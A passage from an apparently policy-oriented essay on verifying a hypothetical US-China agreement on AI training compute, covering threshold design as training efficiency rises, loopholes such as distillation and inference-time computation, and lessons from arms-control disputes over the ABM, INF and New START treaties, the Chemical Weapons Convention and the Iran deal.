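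High salaries could solve much of this. Paying 275 inspectors $1 million each would cost $275 million a year, far less than the $120 billion that Baker and colleagues estimate for replacing four million chips. Conflicts of interest would be harder to resolve. The people who best understand large training runs have mostly worked for the companies they would inspect, and might hope to return.

### What a FLOP buys

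All these differences affect how well monitors can count. A larger difference is that the amount of compute used to train a model gradually becomes a less reliable measure of its capability. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for roughly as many bombs now as when the IAEA opened in 1957, but the same amount of training compute produces a much more capable model than it did even two years ago.

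Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined 179 models' results on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then related capability to training computation with the equation

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training FLOP, *k* measures how much capability rises with extra computation, and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms. When a developer trains several models by the same method, *b* stays the same, so *k* can be estimated by comparing those models. On average, *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore reach the same capability a year later with about one-sixth of the computation, because *e* to the power 0.297/0.168 is about six.

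The estimate is rough. The value of *k* comes from three families of Llama models, and the full results range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year. When Ho and colleagues consider the models with the best algorithms, whether or not they are the most capable, the central figure is ninefold. They also assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large runs, but didn't have enough data to test this.

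Suppose the example agreement starts with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP because both governments want to be notified of any model at least as capable as the best one that much computation can produce. The table shows how much computation a developer would need to train an equally capable model later, and how many H100s could supply it in 29 days.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | H100s needed after two years |
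|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,800 |
| Ninefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 40 |

If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, a developer could train an equally capable model after two years with one thirty-sixth of the computation. Neither government would have to declare that training run, and the chips would fit in a much smaller building. To keep covering equally capable models, the parties would have to halve the threshold about every 4.6 months.

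Progress may have sped up since then. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's research from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). If *b* were also rising twice as fast, efficiency would increase about 34-fold a year. This is only an illustration, since part of the acceleration could come from other causes, such as more chips.

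In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released data on several generations of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Many took far less, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported. A training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore not have covered most of that year's Claude models.

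A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which California and New York use in their laws on frontier AI, would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's new models that year. Kaplan also expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run. Other companies may use more. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. But an agreement that covers only the less efficient developers would provide poor warning.

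### Computation outside the training run

A threshold can also miss computation that doesn't look like training. Developers usually pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This second stage can add a great deal to the model's capabilities. Radar Digital reported that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

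Both stages change a model's parameters, so both belong to the training run. But reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computation to generate the attempts the model learns from, and this looks much like ordinary use of a model. The drafters would have to state that this computation counts as training. Otherwise an operator could report only the computation that adjusts the parameters and describe the rest as answering questions.

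Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the training FLOP of such a model may not reflect all the computation behind it. Under the example agreement, a company could declare one large run and then produce a series of strong smaller models that it would not have to declare. The parties could close this gap by requiring companies to count part of the larger model's computation toward each smaller model's total, or at least to disclose which models' outputs each smaller model was trained on.

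As Daley points out, some models also become more capable when they compute for longer before answering. A government could train a model just below the threshold and then run it on 100,000 H100s for a month. This could use as much computation as a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, but none of it would count toward the threshold. If the government used the model for AI research or to find weaknesses in a rival's software, the month of use might matter more than another month of training.

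Running models is already a large part of what AI chips do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that it takes up 44 percent of OpenAI's computing power. It also reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than its predecessor, partly because researchers had found more efficient ways to improve performance and partly because OpenAI needed its chips for other work.

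The number of chips a country has is more informative than the size of its largest training run. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, reinforcement learning and the production of training data all need it. A chip register would keep much of its value even if the threshold for training runs became meaningless. The IAEA similarly tracks the material from which a country could make bombs.

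### Other things to count

AI companies have begun to look for a better measure than compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A lower loss generally means a stronger model before reinforcement learning. He wanted companies to commit to stopping at certain levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who thought this much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seemed to come from gains in efficiency.

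Loss would be a difficult basis for a treaty. It doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, so it can misrank their capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3, according to 凤凰网. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies also measure loss on different data, so American and Chinese figures might not be comparable.

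Developers could also manipulate the loss. Kaplan argues that they could make it look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing settings near the end of pretraining, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Faking a poor capability score would cost more, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. This argument works for commercial models but not for a secret model that a government trains for its own use, and the example agreement has to cover both.

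Governments care most about capability, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Monitors would also have to test the model itself, which requires more access than counting chips does. METR had extensive access at Anthropic, but the company removed from the published report most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could still share their main conclusions about risk. Two rival governments might accept a similar arrangement, but each would have to trust conclusions without seeing most of the evidence for them.

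*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that it uses to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, the share falls from 66 to 20 percent. Companies would log every job in chip-hours, and auditors would classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen think additional measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6 percent would be 60,000 chips, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 49 days. Auditors would also have to judge the purpose of each job. The example agreement avoids the need for this by covering all large runs.

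Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how compute is allocated, how much AI research AI systems do, and how well people oversee those systems' actions. A rival would learn more from these figures than from a FLOP count, but the figures would be harder to check because much of the evidence is in a company's internal records.

FLOP still have an advantage over the other measures, because compute accounting lets monitors calculate an upper bound on a site's computation, whatever the operator claims. The other measures depend far more on the operator's cooperation. The example agreement would therefore work better if it kept a compute threshold as the trigger for declarations and asked for the other measures after a developer had made a declaration.

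### Who moves the threshold

A compute threshold has to be revised as training becomes more efficient, and experience with older treaties is discouraging. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add the family of poisons used there to the treaty's lists. The convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes, but the addition took effect only in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the computation needed to train a given AI model would fall by a factor of about 56 in that time.

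Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work because chemical weapons haven't fundamentally changed, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. They expect inspection procedures for AI to need continuous revision.

A consensus rule can stop revision altogether. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, decides everything by consensus. Other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*. In the example agreement, a government with a secret project just below the threshold would have a strong reason to block updates too. Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI institutions have enough technical expertise to adapt quickly, but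 experts can't help much if either party can ignore their advice.

The parties could reduce this problem by writing a schedule into the agreement. The threshold would fall by a factor of six each year unless both governments agreed otherwise, so a veto would leave the schedule in force instead of the old threshold. After two years, the threshold would be four times too low if the true annual gain were threefold, and a little more than two times too high if it were ninefold. A technical body could correct such errors within limits set by the treaty, perhaps moving the threshold by up to a factor of three without a new political decision.

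That body would need to know the threshold's purpose. If the two governments want notice of every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to keep falling. If they mainly want to know about each other's strongest models, the threshold can follow the amount of computation that leading developers use, which may fall, level off or rise again. The second aim suits the example agreement better, because the agreement is mainly meant to warn each government about its rival.

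Lowering the compute threshold also brings in more developers. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic has called since June 2026 for American law to use 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. David Sacks objects that a draft bill with the lower threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about seven million H100-hours. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Sacks's objection is reasonable if crossing the threshold brings expensive safety duties, but weaker if the developer only has to file a declaration and keep records.

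Monitors would reach the limit of what they can detect before most companies reached their own limit. If the parties set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and lowered it sixfold each year, it would be below 10²³ after four years. Sixteen H100s in two servers could then cross it in less than five months, and monitors are unlikely to find every such pair of servers in China or the United States using chip registers or satellites.

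## How arms agreements have handled accusations

If monitors find signs of an undeclared training run, the accused government will probably deny it or offer an innocent explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar arguments about nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Treaties on such weapons avoid tribunals, as Guzman would expect when the stakes are so high. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls it striking how seldom agreements on weapons of mass destruction turn to outsiders to settle disputes, compared with agreements in other fields.

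States have handled accusations of violating arms agreements through commissions that meet in private, referral to a political body, short-notice inspections and, in one case, a timetable ending in automatic sanctions. These procedures may establish the facts or persuade a violator to stop, or they may only record that an agreement has broken down.

### Disputes that commissions settled quietly

The 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, or ABM Treaty, restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments would "consider questions concerning compliance" and ambiguous situations. The commission could not issue rulings. Either government could leave the treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Later nuclear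 treaties between the two countries set up similar commissions under other names.

Most early American complaints concerned ambiguities in the ABM Treaty, according to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000). For example, the treaty banned testing ordinary radars "in an ABM mode", but it was unclear whether this covered a radar whose field of view a missile merely crossed. In the Standing Consultative Commission, the two sides agreed that it did not, provided the radar was doing its normal job and not acting as part of a missile defence.

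A commission could also settle a much more serious compliance problem. The 1991 START treaty banned adding warheads to existing types of long-range missile. In 2007 Russia tested its Topol-M missile with several warheads instead of one and declared it a new type, the RS-24. START required a new type to look different from the old one, and this missile did not. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, write that this would normally count as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of extra warheads. The United States chose not to accuse Russia. The treaty's commission agreed that Russia would mark the launcher with paint and attach a red box to the missile's container, so that inspectors could tell the two types apart.

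Russia knew what it was doing, so this was more than a technical dispute. But Russia acted openly, and both governments wanted the treaty to continue. A formal finding would have harmed Russia and endangered a treaty that the United States valued, which is close to what Guzman means by a joint loss.

A US-China commission could probably handle many disputes under the example agreement this way, such as whether work on three clusters was one training run or which computation an operator had to count. It would have more trouble with a run that one government had deliberately hidden.

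### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar deep inland might help guide interceptors and so support the nationwide defence that the treaty banned. In the early 1980s, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Podvig and Woolf think that Soviet planners chose the site for convenience and that the radar was unsuitable for guiding interceptors.

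American officials raised the Krasnoyarsk radar in the commission in 1983. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and suggested a definition of "periphery" that would include Krasnoyarsk. In 1987 three members of the US Congress visited the site and doubted that the radar would be much use for tracking objects in space. Soviet representatives conceded this in the commission. An internal Soviet note from December 1986 had already acknowledged that the radar contradicted the treaty.

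The facts were therefore fairly clear well before the Soviet Union changed course. In August 1988, the United States complained in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) that five years of requests had achieved nothing, and warned that there could be no new treaty on strategic arms while the radar existed. According to State Department records, the United States wanted the Soviet Union to take down the antennas and the buildings that held them, not just halt construction.

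Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a new arms treaty and agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been "an open violation", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

The commission helped the two governments agree on what they were disputing. The pressure came from outside the commission, because the Soviet Union would have lost a treaty it wanted. The outcome also depended on relative bargaining power. The Soviet Union complained that new American radars in Greenland and Britain broke the same treaty. That complaint failed, although Podvig and Woolf think it had some technical merit. A neutral judge might have treated the two complaints more evenly.

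A concession may also look like a mistake later. The Soviet Union gave up its radar in 1989, partly to save the ABM Treaty, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. Dmitry Stefanovich argues in IFSH's *UNIDIR Paper on the History of US-Russian Arms Control Compliance* that confidence in arms control suffers when one side makes a concession to preserve a treaty and the other then withdraws.

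### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Article XIII, quoted in *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016), required both governments to meet in a Special Verification Commission if either asked to discuss compliance.

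The United States noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008, raised it privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014. The treaty's Special Verification Commission did not discuss the accusation until November 2016, at its first meeting in 13 years (Reif 2016, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*). It met once more, in December 2017.

The dispute was about a cruise missile called the 9M729. American intelligence concluded that Russia had first tested it from a fixed launcher at ranges well over 500 kilometres, which was lawful for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and then from a mobile launcher on land at ranges below 500 kilometres. Neither kind of test looked like a violation by itself, but together they gave Russia a banned weapon. Russia denied that the missile had exceeded the treaty's range limit and said that its longest flight was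 under 480 kilometres.

The accusation therefore depended on whether the two launchers had fired the same type of missile. Podvig and Woolf believe the United States had convincing evidence that they had, but Washington showed it only to some NATO allies. It did not publicly name the missile until late 2017 or explain the alleged violation until November 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes that American officials had given Russia other details, including the coordinates of the tests and the names of the manufacturers. Russia must have known which missile they meant, but it could still say the charge was unproven.

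In January 2019, Russia offered to display the 9M729, a missile that the United States said violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The United States refused, because looking at a missile does not show how far it can fly, and insisted that Russia destroy it. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, notes that the treaty's commission for resolving disputes did not meet that year. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February, and the treaty ended in August.

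A court would probably not have saved the INF Treaty. It would have needed the secret evidence against Russia, which the United States might have refused to hand over. Donald Trump also cited China's absence from the treaty as a reason for leaving, and no ruling against Russia could have changed that. Inspections might have helped more, but the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001 and were never designed to check a new missile's range. Under the example agreement, a court could have the same trouble getting evidence if the main evidence of a secret training run came from a spy or a hacked computer.

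### When a government boycotts the commission

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, required its commission to meet at least twice a year. By February 2023 the commission had met 19 times. The two countries had also carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

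The United States and Russia halted inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites, saying that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors away. In November, Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission four days before it was due to start, blaming the poor state of relations. The United States then formally accused Russia of violating the treaty both by refusing inspections and by refusing to meet.

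Vladimir Putin responded in February 2023 by suspending Russia's participation in New START. The treaty's withdrawal clause, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice but does not provide for suspension. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and began withholding its own data and notifications. It described these steps as reversible measures to bring Russia back into compliance.

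The countermeasures did not work, because withdrawing one's own compliance, Guzman's partial substitute for damages, puts little pressure on a government that has already decided it can do without the information. Russia still said it would keep to New START's limits on warheads. Thomas Wright, a former American official, called what remained of the treaty a "zombie extension", RFE/RL reported. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, and Trump said he wanted a new one instead of an extension, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty’s End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026).

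The parties to New START did not need a tribunal to establish that Russia had kept inspectors out. Russia did so because of the war in Ukraine and the wider collapse in relations, and the parties could use the treaty's procedure only to record the refusal.

### North Korea and the Security Council

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty has no dispute clause, but it requires members without nuclear weapons to sign inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the standard text, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors may report a country to the UN Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that it has kept nuclear material out of weapons. The Board can do this without proving that the country is building a bomb.

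Under the same text, either side can take most disputes about the agreement to arbitrators, whose rulings are binding. The arbitration clause excludes disputes over the Board's finding on diversion, the most important question under the agreement.

In 1992 North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had extracted from reactor fuel on a single occasion. The IAEA's laboratory analysis showed that it had extracted plutonium several times. Satellite images also suggested that there were two undeclared waste sites, which the agency asked to inspect in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on April 1. In May the Council, with China abstaining, called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

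North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after direct talks with the United States. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, left the treaty. The Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred the case to the UN Security Council again the following month, but the Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

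The IAEA did its part well, exposing a false declaration within about a year. The accused state changed its behaviour for eight years, but mainly because the United States offered something in return. Wasil and colleagues point out that the agency cannot act on its findings itself and can only refer them to its members and the UN Security Council. Referral has more effect when the Council's permanent members agree, as they did on Iran, where UN sanctions helped lead to a deal in 2015. Referral would be nearly useless for enforcing the example agreement, because the United States and China can each veto a resolution against themselves.

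### The inspection that nobody has requested

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government can ask another to explain a suspicious activity, and the answer is due within ten days. The requesting government can also ask the convention's Executive Council to obtain an answer or have experts examine the evidence. It can request a challenge inspection anywhere in the other country without taking either step first. The accused government gets as little as 12 hours' notice and has no right to refuse, though it may protect secrets unrelated to the convention.

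The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote to do so within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the vote. In MIRI's November draft, by contrast, the two-member council has to agree before an inspection can begin.

No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 22 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention (Trapp, 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*), and none is known to have requested one since. States had many opportunities, such as in the convention's early years, when the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection.

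The hardest test was Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American attack, after someone had used the nerve agent sarin near Damascus. Inspectors removed or destroyed the weapons Syria declared, but in 2014 there were reports of new chemical attacks and doubts about the declaration. The Council had given member states an additional right to have suspicious Syrian sites inspected, which the Council could not block, but no state used that right either.

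The head of the OPCW, the convention's organisation, instead set up two investigating teams with Syria's consent. Trapp explains that governments feared the political risks of a formal challenge, and that a failed challenge might have damaged the procedure. But member states had not negotiated the teams' rules or standard of proof, so Syria and Russia found it easier to attack the teams' conclusions.

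Russia's protection of Syria partly explains this reluctance, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues would expect, but Russia would have needed 31 votes to stop an inspection. The accusers probably worried more about what would follow a request for one. Syria might have refused to admit inspectors, which would have forced the accusers to respond, or the inspectors might have found nothing, which would have helped Syria claim innocence.

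The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after an attack in Douma on April 7, 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead, and questions their choice of one target. An inspection would have been a better way to learn what was at the sites, but it would have done less to punish the attack, and punishment was part of the bombing's purpose.

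In June 2018, the member states voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks. In 2020, its investigators found reasonable grounds to blame Syrian government forces for several attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In April 2021, the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office. The investigators had assigned responsibility three years after the attacks, but the penalty was small and the Syrian government still did not give a full account of its weapons.

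The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked much better when governments admitted the problem. Almost a third of members had not submitted their first declarations by the end of 1999, and the OPCW responded with reminders, visits and legal help. Later, it became clear that Russia and the United States would miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. This was a breach of a central promise, but nobody suspected deceit. The members agreed to regular reports, visits and new timetables, in a decision that used the word "compliance" only twice. Trapp notes that the members deliberately avoided the convention's article on penalties to keep the two governments cooperating.

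### Sanctions that return unless someone stops them

The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme. It also set out what would happen if one party accused another of a serious breach.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| A commission of all the parties tries to settle the dispute | 15 days |
| Foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board, or both, consider it | 15 days |
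| The commission considers the board's non-binding opinion | 5 days |
| The accuser notifies the Security Council, and UN sanctions return unless the Council votes to prevent it | 30 days |

The process took 65 days unless the parties agreed to extend the early stages. The last step, known as snapback, reversed the usual effect of a veto. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions on Iran. Under snapback, the old sanctions returned unless the UN Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and the United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution.

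The United States did not use these steps before it left the deal in 2018. It objected mainly that the deal was too narrow. IAEA reports showed that Iran was still complying at the time. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year and argued that the American withdrawal entitled it to do so. Britain, France and Germany started the dispute procedure in January 2020, then extended the deadlines without result. That August the United States tried to trigger snapback, but 13 of the Council's 15 members objected, mostly because the United States had left the deal, so the automatic penalty still depended on agreement about who could trigger it.

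The option to restore UN sanctions on Iran was due to expire in October 2025. On August 28, Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council that they were using it, but offered a delay if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran agreed with the IAEA in September on how inspections might resume, but the three governments did not think this was enough. A resolution to keep the sanctions from returning got only four votes, and the sanctions returned on September 28. Iran, Russia and China rejected their return as invalid, and Iran later abandoned its arrangement with the IAEA.

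Iran had openly enriched uranium to 60 percent, against the deal's limit of 3.67 percent, and the parties disagreed mainly about who had broken the deal first. The threat of sanctions produced a small concession from Iran, but imposing them removed its reason to keep that concession. Snapback worked legally because countries friendly to Iran could not veto it, but it had less practical effect because two of them, both major powers, refused to apply the sanctions.

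The timetable also didn't prevent the use of force. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before the Europeans triggered snapback. The attacks on Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 are some evidence against MIRI's hope that short deadlines would prevent the use of force, although neither target could threaten its attackers as seriously as China and the United States can threaten each other.

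Snapback would also add less to a treaty with only two members. If penalties took effect unless both governments agreed to stop them, the accuser could always refuse, so the procedure would amount to a right to retaliate after a fixed delay. That could still be useful, because the delay would leave time for talks and the governments would have agreed beforehand on the form of retaliation.

### Why there was no judge

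None of these agreements let a court or arbitrator give a binding ruling on whether a state had broken its central promise. This fits Guzman's prediction about high stakes. The arbitration clause in the IAEA's agreements is particularly good evidence for it, because the same parties accepted arbitration for lesser disputes but excluded it for the most serious one.

Guzman's explanation is harder to confirm than the prediction. Governments may have avoided judges to limit joint losses, but they may also have wanted to protect intelligence or keep outsiders from ruling on their security. The red box and the missed destruction deadline support the joint-loss explanation, since governments that valued a treaty avoided even an informal finding of guilt. The Krasnoyarsk case supports it less well, because the Reagan administration wanted to damage the Soviet Union's reputation, partly to help defend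 an American missile-defence programme that was itself hard to reconcile with the ABM Treaty.

The lack of a neutral judge was seldom the main problem in these disputes. The facts about New START inspections and Iranian enrichment were public, and North Korea ignored a finding against it. A neutral finding might have mattered most in the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, but only if investigators could have seen the evidence and tested the missile.

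These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often procedures succeed. Podvig and Woolf call their three cases illustrative and leave out disputes that Moscow raised. The press reports failures, but commissions settle most problems in private. For almost 12 years under New START, the United States did not formally accuse Russia of a violation. A procedure may also deter violations, and those successes would go unreported.

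Other gaps in the evidence make the agreements look better than they were. Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty until defectors exposed it. While other governments did not know about the programme, they could not bring an accusation for any procedure to handle.

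## Judging uncertain evidence in time to act

In most of the arms disputes, governments eventually established the main facts. A dispute about AI training might begin with much vaguer evidence, such as an odd power reading at a data centre that, according to its operator, is only used to answer users' questions. Someone would have to decide what the reading meant while the suspected training run was still under way.

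### How much to believe a flag

Suppose monitors have a list of 1,000 suspicious sites, and 5 percent of them hide an undeclared training run. A test catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites. It will flag 45 of the 50 violators, but also 47 or 48 of the 950 innocent sites, because there are so many of them. Only about 49 percent of the flagged sites will be violators.

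A second test with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, and much less if the same unusual but lawful workload can cause false alarms in both.

| Evidence | Violators flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site hides a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| Two independent tests | 40.5 | 2.4 | 94% |
| Two tests, where half the innocent sites that fool one also fool the other | 40.5 | 23.8 | 63% |
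| Two tests that always agree | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |

Extra certainty has a price, since monitors who insist on two independent flags will miss 19 percent of violations instead of 10.

Nobody knows the real error rates of these monitoring mechanisms yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the treaty proposals it reviews depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form good enough for governance. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) give the best available figures for one such mechanism in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, where they simulated a power meter outside the operator's control. In five-minute readings, their method caught at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, and it raised false alarms in 1 percent of readings from innocent sites. Against the best hiding method they found, it caught 87 percent of runs within a day,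 with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per site.

Those rates are impressive, but many flags could still be wrong if violations are rare. If one data centre in 500 hides a run, a flag from the day-long test is right only about 64 percent of the time. If monitors restarted the test every morning to catch new runs, they would flag an innocent site about every two days.

Watching for longer doesn't always help either, because the 288 five-minute readings in a day are not independent tests. The meter detects a regular rhythm in power use, and Kimpson and colleagues note that some lawful work may have the same rhythm. An innocent site doing such work could look guilty all day. In the simulation, 25 of the 200 best-hidden runs would probably have escaped detection however long the meter ran. Real data centres may also behave differently from simulated ones.

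A second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence. After a suspicious power reading, monitors would learn more from re-running part of the declared work or interviewing staff than from installing another power meter. *Verification for International AI Governance* also recommends combining tools that make up for one another's weaknesses.

The two governments would also need to agree on the error rates before anyone used the tests to make an accusation. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system. AI negotiators can't wait that long, so Daley suggests short cycles of joint testing. If American and Chinese engineers had measured a meter's false-alarm rate together, neither government could easily invent a different one when the meter flagged one of its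 own sites.

### Can a ruling come before the model?

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s. The table gives two invented timetables for handling a suspicion about such a run. The fast one uses MIRI's deadlines for an explanation and for access, and the slow one uses the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation.

| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
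| Detect something suspicious | 1 day | 14 days |
| Ask for an explanation and receive it | 5 days | 10 days |
| Vote on an inspection | 1 day | 14 days |
| Get inspectors into the site | 1 day | 7 days |
| Inspect and report | 7 days | 30 days |
| Decide whether there was a breach | 2 days | 30 days |
| **Total** | **17 days** | **105 days** |

On the fast timetable, the ruling comes when the training run is 58 percent complete, but on the slow one it comes 11 weeks after the model has been trained. The 65-day procedure in the Iran deal would also have been too slow.

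Training runs have been getting longer, which gives monitors more time to act. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects them to level off at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. Even the slow procedure could finish during a nine-month run. But a government that expected an inquiry would have a strong reason to hurry. With 300,000 H100s, it could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under ten days, though the chips alone would draw about 210 megawatts, which would make the site harder to hide.

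Monitors might also notice preparations for a final training run. Companies first run experiments, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that this work uses more computation than the final run. Under the example agreement, each of these jobs would be lawful if it stayed below the threshold. Noticing them could justify an early question to the other government, but not a finding against it.

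A ruling made after the developer has copied the finished model comes too late to prevent that secret training run, though it can still inform the injured government and may discourage the next one. Delay does even more harm if AI development is speeding up, as METR found at Anthropic.

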